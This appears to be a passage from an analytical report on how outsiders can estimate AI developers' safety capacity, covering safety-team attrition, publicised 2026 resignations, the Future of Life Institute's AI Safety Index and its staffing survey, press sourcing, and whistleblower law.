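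Both of Kokotajlo's numbers were approximate. If the original group had 27 to 33 members and 14 to 18 remained, between 33% and 58% had left. Kokotajlo had firsthand knowledge of the group, but he had left four months before the interview. He still had friends doing safety work there.

The names in press reports fit the estimate fairly well. Goldman lists eight people who left in addition to Superalignment's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and William Saunders had also left by mid-May, for a total of 13. Goldman did not publish a full list, so these may not be exactly the people Kokotajlo had in mind.

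The attrition formula divides the 14 departures by the group's average size of about 23, which gives a rate of 61% for roughly the first eight months of 2024, compared with 47%. Neither figure includes new hires. The group also excluded people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. If there had been 100 of them and none had left, the same 14 departures would have been 11% of all safety staff.

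Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI concentrated on products, but he could not speak to everyone's reasons. In its statement to Goldman, OpenAI defended its safety record but gave no headcount. By October, Fortune was writing that it had become clear that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left. It no longer attributed the estimate to Kokotajlo or limited it to staff working on long-term risk.

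Even so, the estimate is good evidence that this group shrank unusually fast. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2026) puts attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9% a year. On the lowest plausible reading of Kokotajlo's numbers, the group lost 33% of its staff in eight months.

### Three public resignations in 2026

Three resignations drew wide attention in 2026, two at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

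| Made public | Who left | Job | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second week of February | Mrinank Sharma | Head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team | Nothing specific, but wrote of pressure to compromise on values |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic | Developers are racing towards self-improving superintelligence |
| 3 October | David Robinson | Member of OpenAI's safety team | OpenAI relies on trial and error and takes too little care |

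Sharma's letter is the hardest to interpret. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes its warning that "the world is in peril" and notes that Sharma did not specify in it why he was leaving. According to Tech Brew (2026), he was worried about more than AI, felt constant pressure to "set aside what matters most", and planned to study poetry. Anthropic lost the head of a safety team, but the letter is weak evidence that the company was neglecting safety, because Sharma does not describe any decision he thought was wrong.

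In the same week, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, announced her resignation from OpenAI in a newspaper article. Tech Brew reports that she left because OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that the company would come under commercial pressure to exploit what users had confided to the chatbot. Her complaint is serious, but a tracker focused on catastrophic risk might well leave this resignation out.

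Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, and not on safety, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said that neither was acting responsibly. He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that others inside and outside the industry share his concerns.

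Coxon's departure left Anthropic's safety headcount unchanged, and because he left the industry, no rival gained a researcher. His evidence about Anthropic is also more limited than the publicity suggested. He had been there for only four months, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

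Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems appear. He wanted safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation, with layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

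OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it was tightening security in its test systems and working more with outside testers. OpenAI's decision that week to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra supports its claim that it sometimes holds models back, but doesn't show whether it takes enough care with the models it releases.

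Robinson's exit would barely change OpenAI's staff count, but it was probably a larger loss than that suggests, since few others are likely to have worked on 12 of its safety reports. The effect on current work is less certain. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) says he "previously led" the safety team's transparency work, so someone else may already have taken over.

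### The exits nobody hears about

Sharma, Coxon and Robinson publicly explained why they left, which most people who change jobs don't do. At the 9% attrition rate that SignalFire reports for engineers at large technology companies, a safety group of 200 would lose 18 people a year. An outsider who reads about two or three of those departures can't tell whether five or fifty other people left.

Departing staff who hold a large stake in a company that is about to list its shares have a financial reason not to criticise it, which may keep some of them quiet. Coxon left Anthropic two months short of the six that employees must stay before their stock vests. He told Axios that he therefore no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

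How much publicity a departure gets also depends on the employer. Axios found Coxon's resignation particularly striking because Anthropic has a reputation for caution. The same letter from someone leaving a company with a poor safety reputation might have attracted less attention.

A list of public resignations can be misleading. In a hypothetical case, two companies each start the year with 200 safety staff and lose 20. At the first, five of those who leave publish their reasons, and the company hires 50 new safety staff. At the second, one person speaks publicly about leaving, and the company hires nobody. The first company now has 230 safety staff and the second has 180, but anyone who followed only the news would think the first was the one in trouble.

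Stated reasons for leaving are biased in the same way. People who leave for better pay rarely write essays about it, so published letters will overstate the share of leavers who disagreed with the company about safety. The letters also leave out people who share the criticism but stay because they think they can do more good inside. They are still valuable as testimony, and Robinson's account of how OpenAI prepares launches would deserve attention even if no one else had left.

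### Retention figures by company

A safety team's attrition rate means little without the rate for the rest of the company. Losing 15% of the team in a year suggests a problem specific to safety if other researchers leave at 5%, but not if they also leave at 15%. For example, several of OpenAI's safety leaders left in summer 2026, but Axios reported that its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer were also leaving, and attributed the changes largely to a new business strategy.

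The fairest comparison for safety staff is with people who do similar work. SignalFire found attrition of about 13% in sales and design at the large technology companies, compared with 9% in engineering. Comparing a safety research team with a whole company, including its salespeople, could therefore make the team look more stable than it should. These benchmarks cover Alphabet and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

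Workforce-data firms have published three sets of figures that compare leading developers. The newest are in the first row.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals per departure, research and advanced engineering | 22 (2025) | 5.7 (2025) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 (2025) |
| Engineers hired per engineer lost, 2025 | 2.68 | 2.18 | 1.17 (Google) | 2.07 |
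| Hires from 2021 to early 2023 still there two years later | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |

None of these figures covers safety staff alone. Alignment researchers and people who train larger models both count as research staff, so a company could lose half of its alignment researchers without much effect on its score.

The first row comes from Zeki's August 2026 analysis, as reported by Nolan. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies. It left out managers and executives, so a head of safety would not appear in the data. It may also miss people who have little public information about them.

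The ratio of arrivals to departures depends as much on hiring as on retention. If two companies of 1,000 people each lose 100, and one hires 2,200 while the other hires 200, their ratios are 22 and 2. Growth figures can help separate the two effects. Zeki puts average annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If both companies grew at those rates in 2025, their ratios imply attrition of about 4% at Anthropic and 14% at OpenAI, though either may have grown faster or slower than its average that year.

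DeepMind's score fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The fall could come from more departures, less hiring or both. The other companies' figures are for 2025 and may have changed, so comparing them with DeepMind's latest figure is slightly unfair to DeepMind.

The second row comes from SignalFire, as reported by OODA Loop. Anthropic leads here too, but with a score of 2.68 instead of 22. SignalFire and the firm behind the first row count different jobs, and SignalFire's figure for Google covers much more than DeepMind. Their agreement on the ranking is some evidence that Anthropic keeps its technical staff better than the others do, but the size of its lead is unknown.

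The third row comes closest to measuring retention. SignalFire (2025) used a platform that tracks more than 650 million professionals. Fortune (2025) describes the people SignalFire followed as employees hired over the last two years, but the table uses the more precise definition from TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Keeping 80% of people for two years is equivalent to losing about 11% a year, and OpenAI's 67% to losing about 18%.

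These figures are old for such a fast-changing industry. They cover people who joined by early 2023, and SignalFire stopped following those people in 2025. SignalFire did not update the figures in its 2026 report.

Outsiders could better estimate the attrition rate among safety staff by following a fixed list of people. Zeki did this for AlphaFold2, DeepMind's protein structure prediction system, and found that 13 of the 2021 paper's 29 authors had left. The same method would work for a developer's safety papers. The period matters when comparing results. The AlphaFold2 group lost 45% of its members, almost the same share as the OpenAI group that Kokotajlo described, but over five years, or about 11% a year.

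Even tracking a fixed list of people can miss job changes within a company. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the paper's authors over the preceding year, some to work on its Gemini models. Anyone tracking safety researchers should check what they work on as well as who employs them.

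## How external raters score developers

Asking a company how many people work on safety is much easier than following hundreds of careers. The Future of Life Institute asks this in its research for the AI Safety Index, which gives each leading developer a letter grade. Few companies give a number, and doing so would barely affect their grade.

### From evidence to a grade

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, which fall into six domains. Each indicator is a collection of facts about one practice, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems.

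| Domain | Indicators | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published rules for identifying and managing severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
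| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, and positions on regulation |

The Institute's staff gathered company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June. On 20 April they emailed the companies a 35-question survey to fill gaps in the public record. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

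Seven outside experts on AI and its governance then read the evidence. Each gave every company one letter grade for a whole domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The Institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so two reviewers could read the same evidence and care about different parts of it. It converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averaged them twice:

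domain score = average of the reviewers' grades for that domain

overall score = average of the six domain scores

The six domains count equally, so an indicator tends to matter more in a domain that has fewer of them. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, each of the four on safety frameworks would be worth about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing about 1.7%.

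The table also includes the scores from the two previous editions, which the Future of Life Institute published in July and December 2025.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− |
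| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 | F |

One passage in the July 2026 edition gives OpenAI a C+, but the tables and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) give it a C. The tables are probably right. The Institute appears to award the highest letter whose value a score reaches, and a C+ starts at 2.3. By that rule, OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03 points. If four reviewers graded each domain, they gave OpenAI 24 grades, and raising two of those by one step would have kept it at a C+.

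DeepSeek's scores are a better reason to distrust small changes. Its score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, although the company never returned the survey or published a safety framework. Over the same three editions, the panel went from six reviewers to eight to seven, and the number of indicators rose from 33 to 35 to 37. Those changes probably explain at least part of the swing.

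### What the indicators miss

None of the 37 indicators directly measures headcount, compute share, budget or attrition. The Index does contain some evidence related to each.

| Part of safety capacity | Nearest evidence in the Index |
|---|---|
| Headcount | Answers to one survey question about safety teams |
| Compute share | Promises that risk staff will have enough computing resources |
| Budget | Grants to outside researchers |
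| Authority of safety leads | Decision rules, advisory groups and board oversight |
| Attrition | Individual cases of alleged retaliation or silencing |

Authority is the only one of the five that reviewers can assess in any detail, and in this edition they criticised OpenAI's leadership for being able to override its safety advisers. On compute, the Institute records that Meta's framework promises the Director of Alignment and Risk sufficient "human, financial, and computational resources". Meta could keep that promise with 1% of its research compute or with 20%, depending on who decides what is sufficient.

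The funding listed in the Index mostly went to people outside the companies. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute had created for independent alignment research. Like the OpenAI Foundation's pledge, that money is for the wider field rather than the company's own safety teams. The cases of alleged retaliation may reveal a lot about how a company treats dissent, but nobody could calculate an attrition rate from them.

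The Institute files the answers about safety teams under "culture". Culture is one of six rows in the risk governance indicator, which is one of four indicators in the safety frameworks domain. If reviewers gave equal weight to everything at each level, that row's share of the overall score would be:

1/6 × 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/144, or about 0.7%

Raising a company's grade on this row from an F to an A+ would therefore add 0.03 points to its overall score. The row also covers internal reporting channels and protection from retaliation, so the size of the safety team would account for only part of that increase.

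Reviewers can give teams more weight than this, and in one case they evidently did. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published safety framework. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F in that domain, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, which the Institute attributes partly to their dedicated safety teams. Alibaba Cloud had not returned the survey, so the reviewers gave it credit for its team without a survey answer on the team's size.

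The Institute has also commented on safety capacity without having a figure for it. In July 2025 it advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". It did not repeat that advice to OpenAI in the next two editions, although OpenAI never supplied a figure that would show whether it had rebuilt any capacity.

### The question about safety teams

The survey has one question about staff numbers, for companies with teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research". These companies should give each team's name and mission, and an approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers, counting each person once, by primary team.

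Even complete answers would not be enough on their own to calculate a safety headcount ratio, because the question omits the company's total research staff. The question also combines two ways of counting, by full-time equivalent and by primary team. An engineer who spends three days a week on a safety team and two on a product is 0.6 of a full-time equivalent in safety, but counts as one person by primary team.

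The companies' answers over three editions are below. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral never returned the survey in an edition that graded them.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No survey | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| OpenAI | Described teams, no number | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No survey | Blank | Blank |
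| Meta | No survey | No survey | Named teams, no number |
| xAI | 3 + 1 | Blank | No survey |
| Z.ai | Declined as confidential | "20~30" | "10+" |

Companies returned the survey 13 times across these three editions and gave a number three times. All three numbers came from xAI and Z.ai, neither of which scored above a D overall in those editions. The three highest-ranked companies, which probably employ most of the safety staff that outsiders want to count, have never given one.

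Commercial secrecy may explain some of the silence, since headcount is fairly sensitive. But Z.ai called its number confidential in July 2025 and disclosed a rough one five months later, so secrecy does not always prevent an answer. A company may also worry about how its number will look. If it reports 60 people and a rival with a looser definition reports 200, it will look worse for answering honestly than if it had left the cell blank.

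### Z.ai's two numbers

Z.ai's answers are weak evidence that it cut its safety staff, because they cover different teams. In December, it listed about 25 people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Post-training turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and much of that work has little to do with safety. In July, Z.ai listed only a "Safety Center" of about ten people.

Suppose Z.ai had 25 people in the three teams in December, 12 of them in the safety team. If the same 12 people made up the Safety Center in July, "10+" would be correct even though nobody had left. It would also be correct for a team of 30. The two answers don't rule out a real cut either.

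In its July answer, Z.ai described the Safety Center's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and building classifiers. It listed no team for longer-term research. In December, Z.ai had declined to describe its teams' work. A tracker should therefore record the two numbers as separate measurements, each with the team names beside it, and not as a trend.

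xAI's answer from July 2025 is the most specific of the three. It reported three people who worked on both longer-term research and product safety, and one who worked only on product safety. A year later, when xAI had stopped answering, the Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. Four people could fit that description, as could the two or three in later press reports. Still, a reader who saw only the 2026 edition wouldn't know that xAI had once reported any safety staff at all.

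### Named teams and misplaced answers

Team names are still worth collecting. OpenAI listed seven safety subteams and projects in December 2025 and the same seven plus "Preparedness" in July 2026, which is consistent with the appointment of a new head of preparedness in February. But the list doesn't show whether 40 people work on safety or 400. Some of the eight entries are projects, so the same people may work on several of them.

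Such lists also go out of date quickly. In its answer, OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese as the leaders of its safety teams, but Heidecke announced his departure in the month the Index appeared.

Anyone who uses the survey table should also check it for clerical errors. One question is whether the company released the same version of its latest model that it had put through its final safety tests. The cell for OpenAI contains an answer about Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, and the same text appears in Google DeepMind's column. Someone who copied the cell would report that OpenAI had modified its model after testing. OpenAI's own answer is missing, though in December the company had answered that the versions were the same.

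This error makes Google DeepMind's blank cell on safety teams harder to interpret. The company may have skipped the question, or the Future of Life Institute may have lost the answer when it laid out the table. The cell was also blank in December, so it seems more likely that the company skipped the question. For the July 2025 edition, the Institute posted each company's reply as a separate file, which is a better source than the table.

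### Grades that mix disclosure with practice

The Institute says its main difficulty is that companies control what they disclose, so it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that doesn't publicize its good ones. If one developer had 200 safety researchers and published nothing about them, while another had 20 and named every team, the second would probably get the better grade for culture.

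Reviewers handled missing evidence in different ways. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Both views are defensible, but they lead to different grades from the same lack of evidence. Reviewers also applied some evidence unevenly. Several of the companies have sought military work, yet the Institute notes that reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic.

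Since individual grades are confidential, readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. If one reviewer gives a B and another an F, the average is 1.5, which is a D+. A D+ and a C− produce the same average and letter, even though those two reviewers broadly agree that the company is weak and the first two disagree sharply. Publishing the range of grades for each domain would show the disagreement without identifying any reviewer.

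Reviewers' discretion can also lead to grades that seem to contradict their comments. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development if its safeguards fell behind, and one reviewer thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks still rose from a C+ in December to a B− in July. Meta removed a rule that would have stopped development at its highest risk level, and its grade rose from a D+ to a C−. Both companies had published more detailed frameworks, and Anthropic had added a commitment to outside reviews, so the higher grades are understandable. But because each company gets a single grade for its framework, better documentation can obscure a weaker commitment.

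A few indicators measure something other than safety capacity. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be controlled. A company could oppose this ban and still employ many safety researchers, though someone who supports the ban may consider endorsement a fair test of responsibility.

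The Institute also states that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. If a company with 60 safety researchers reported 100, the Institute would have little choice but to publish that figure. Outsiders could sometimes catch underreporting, for example if a company reported ten safety researchers but an analyst found 40 of its employees on recent safety papers.

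Comparing the Index with other ratings is a weaker check than it looks, because the raters share material. In July 2025 the Institute took its assessment of safety frameworks from SaferAI. By July 2026 the Institute's own reviewers did the grading, but they still used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. If both organisations rank Anthropic first, their agreement supports that ranking less than it would if each had collected its own evidence.

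### AI Lab Watch and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates how leading developers try to prevent catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute relies on the site's record of the safety research that companies publish. That record has the same faults as any count of publications when used to estimate staff numbers.

The record is also out of date. According to the Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025, and a companion site on companies' safety claims two weeks before that. For the July 2026 Index, the Institute had to add newer research and work from companies that AI Lab Watch did not cover. Someone who used only the site would miss every company's most recent research and might mistake the gap for a decline in research.

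*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) in 2023, 2024 and 2025, scores how much AI companies disclose. The researchers ask each company to submit a report. In 2025 they made the requirements stricter and added questions about how the companies operate, where earlier editions had concentrated on the technology. Their outline of the changes mentions organisational practices in general, but not safety staff, compute or budgets.

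One advantage of a pure transparency score over the Safety Index is that nobody should mistake it for a measure of safety. A developer that disclosed spending 1% of its budget on safety would deserve full marks for disclosure and perhaps a poor grade for the amount. Scoring the two separately would make a change in either score much easier to interpret.

Stanford CRFM reports that companies engaged less with its researchers in 2025 than in 2024. Most companies submitted a report, but the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six, using an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Anthropic and xAI were among the six, although both returned the Future of Life Institute's survey in late 2025. A company's refusal to answer one rater is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse another.

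### Whether public grades lead to disclosure

Raters argue that publishing the gaps gives companies a reason to fill them. In a summary of the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) wrote that competition often rewards profit over safety. It said it hoped to counter this by making companies' practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

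Survey participation is the most direct evidence for this. Three of seven companies returned the survey in July 2025 and five of eight in December, as Fortune (2025) also reported. The Institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called the five responses "a win for transparency" and described them as a first. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had answered in July, so the new participants were Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The December edition urged Meta to complete the survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. But xAI dropped out, so the total stayed at five, now out of nine companies.

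Whistleblowing policies provide a second test. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company that had published its full policy, and the Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to do the same. A year later Anthropic had published its policy, and Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details. The grades may have helped, but companies also faced other pressures. California now requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report serious risks, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that more organisations of all kinds were adopting policies on responsible AI. OpenAI published its policy only after the press revealed restrictive terms in it.

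Bad grades trouble some companies less than others. The American Bazaar reported that when reporters asked for comment on the December results, xAI sent what seemed to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company shares its safety frameworks, evaluations and research, and invests heavily. OpenAI could have put a number on part of that investment in response to the staffing question, but it left the number out. The leading companies also weakened their promises to pause despite the prospect of a public grade, and Axios made that weakening the main point of its report on the July results.

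The pressure has had no visible effect on the disclosure of staff numbers. One company gave a figure in each of the three editions. However, the Institute has hardly tried to get these figures. In its published recommendations, it recommends building a safety team and investing more in safety research, but it never asks companies to disclose how many people they employ on safety. Anthropic ranked first in July 2025 without returning the survey at all, so leaving one question blank would probably have done little to lower its ranking.

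The Institute could easily test its theory by scoring the staffing answer as a separate indicator. Companies that find an exact number too sensitive could choose a range, such as 10 to 49 or 50 to 199. They would also need to give the date, the teams included and a similar range for total research staff, and to report on the same teams in the next edition. If the largest developers still left the question blank, their grades would at least reflect the refusal.

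## How reporters obtain internal figures and how accurate they are

A developer that leaves a rater's staffing question blank may still employ dozens of people who know the answer. Reporters ask those people instead.

### From a tip to a published figure

A news story on safety resources usually begins with a leak or an interview. The reporter looks for a second source for the same fact, and for documents such as memos, budgets or internal messages. Before publishing, the reporter sends the main claims to the company and asks for comment. The company may confirm, dispute or redefine a figure, or ignore the request.

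A second source protects against a first one who misremembers or invents, provided that neither learned the fact from the other. A document establishes the wording and the date. Reporters also ask the company for comment, which lets it correct mistakes. A company that knows the right number and stays silent gives up an easy chance to discredit the story, but its silence doesn't confirm the reported number, because it may lack the staff to respond. Twitter never said how many contract workers it dismissed in November 2022, but Fortune (2022) noted that it had also gutted its communications department.

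Kahn's 2024 report on OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute was unusually well sourced. His half a dozen anonymous sources all said the Superalignment team never got close to that amount. Five of them supported the public complaint about compute made by Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever. They said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members briefly removed Sam Altman. One source disagreed about the timing and said the team had lacked compute from the start.

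That disagreement about when the shortage began makes the main claim more believable, because people who had agreed on a story would probably have told the same one. If the shortage began with the boardroom fight, the team may have been denied compute because of its leader's part in it, but if the shortage existed from the start, OpenAI may never have planned to give the team much compute in the early years.

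Kahn also named two executives involved in refusing the team's requests, Bob McGrew and Mira Murati, which made the claim easier to refute. Neither they nor OpenAI replied.

The article cites no internal document on compute and gives no figure for the share the team received. People close to the team knew which requests leadership had turned down, but may have had only a rough idea of OpenAI's total compute. That is enough to say that the team got far less than 20%, but not to tell 1% from 3%. The later figure of 1–2%, which daily.dev relays from the *New Yorker*, therefore needs better evidence than Kahn's claim did. OpenAI later told senators that the pledge covered safety work across the company, which redefined the figure in a way that sources from a single team could neither confirm nor refute.

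### Tracing the xAI figure

The claim that xAI's safety team had only two or three people has appeared in many places, but it seems to come from one *Washington Post* investigation of early February 2026. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that the team had been that small "for most of 2025", citing two people. They had interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and the social network X. They had also obtained documents, including a waiver about explicit content and the instructions for xAI's chatbots, but they cite none for the size of the team. Musk and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment.

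The figure covers only the people in charge of preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A few senior leaders in product safety, AI safety and model behaviour shared responsibility for preventing widespread harm, and three of them announced their departures in December. X also had its own safety teams, which repeatedly warned management about the image tools. Counting all these people would give a larger number.

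Even so, the figure is probably about right for the narrow group, because it is close to the number xAI itself gave the Future of Life Institute in July 2025, which was three people plus one who worked only on product safety. Outsiders can rarely compare a leak with the company's own answer from the same year.

Some detail disappeared as other outlets repeated the number. heise online's *Sexualized deepfakes from Grok possibly calculated* kept the period and attributed the figure to the newspaper's insiders. Orain (2026) left out the period and called the group a security team. In March, Mentat's summary of Olson's column gave the number in the present tense. It may have been out of date by then, because Siddiqui and colleagues reported that xAI had started recruiting more safety staff after a scandal over sexualised images. The figure in all four accounts comes from only two informants.

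Other descriptions of xAI are too vague to check. The Nation (2026) had already called its trust and safety team "attenuated" in January, without giving a number. The Decoder quotes a former employee who said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". That is literally false, since xAI had at least a few safety staff, but it suggests that the employee thought management cared little about safety.

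### What keeps sources quiet

Most employees owe their company a duty of confidentiality, so they can be fired for giving a reporter an internal figure, even a correct one. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. At the time, OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause. Staff who refused to sign would forfeit their vested equity, and the company could take it back from those who signed if they criticised the company publicly or even acknowledged that the clause existed.

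After Vox reported on these terms, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never tried to enforce it and that the company was fixing the paperwork. Such a clause can keep people quiet even if it is never enforced. A former employee who has $1 million of equity and sees a 5% chance of losing it by giving an interview faces an expected loss of $50,000, with no personal benefit. Because former staff were also banned from mentioning the clause, outsiders could easily mistake their silence for contentment.

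These pressures affect some employees more than others. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers who openly criticise their employers, which they can do because they are so hard to replace. The person who schedules a safety team's compute or manages its hiring may know the figures better but has much less leverage. Reporters will therefore hear more from famous researchers about strategy than from operations staff about budgets.

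### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a program manager.

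OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later, after the three published their letter, OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company also denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI has not published the specific violations.

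Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to Korbak and colleagues, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. They also wrote that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

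Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. The three deny leaking to The Information, which had reported in September that OpenAI's new Astra model might be harder to monitor. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

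The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while the investigation was under way. Korbak could therefore have acted in good faith and still broken a rule as OpenAI now interprets it. An outsider would need to see the policies and the messages to decide, and neither is public.

The effect on other employees matters more for measuring safety capacity than who was right. Staff who can't tell what they may share with an evaluator the company invited will probably share less with METR, and less still with reporters. Fewer leaks about safety at OpenAI after October 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that conditions have improved. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. That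 is somewhat too strong, since the three researchers published details that OpenAI had not, though only after losing their jobs.

### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower law protects some disclosures, but few that would help someone estimate safety capacity. In California, where many developers are based, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a person with authority over them. It does not cover interviews with newspapers. *Why the Legal War Over Grok* explains that the employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a violation of a state or federal statute.

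Suppose an employee learns that a company has cut safety's share of its compute from 6% to 3%. No law sets a minimum share, so the employee has no violation to report. The case might be different if the company had told investors that the share was still 6%, because the employee could then suspect it of misleading them.

A lawsuit against xAI shows how a claimant has to connect a safety complaint to the law. Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges that xAI fired him for complaining that it neglected safety in developing its Grok chatbot. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that, by his account, xAI dismissed him in September 2025, before a planned presentation to its leadership on safety issues. His suit argues that the alleged failures broke rules on consumer protection, internet services, and arms and explosives, among others, according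 to *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026). A complaint that the safety team was too small would have been harder to fit under any of these rules.

The protection also comes late. Kim sued about nine months after the dismissal he describes. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's page about the case, lists lost wages, punitive damages and sometimes forfeited equity among what a successful claimant may recover. That could make up for much of the financial loss, but an employee deciding whether to speak can't count on winning.

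### Testing press figures against X's answers to a regulator

An outsider can check how accurate such reporting is only when a company later has to give the real numbers. The best example comes from social media. After Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022, reporters published several estimates of how far he had cut the staff who dealt with abuse. In June 2023, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent the company a legal notice with questions about online hate. eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* announced the company's answers in January 2024.

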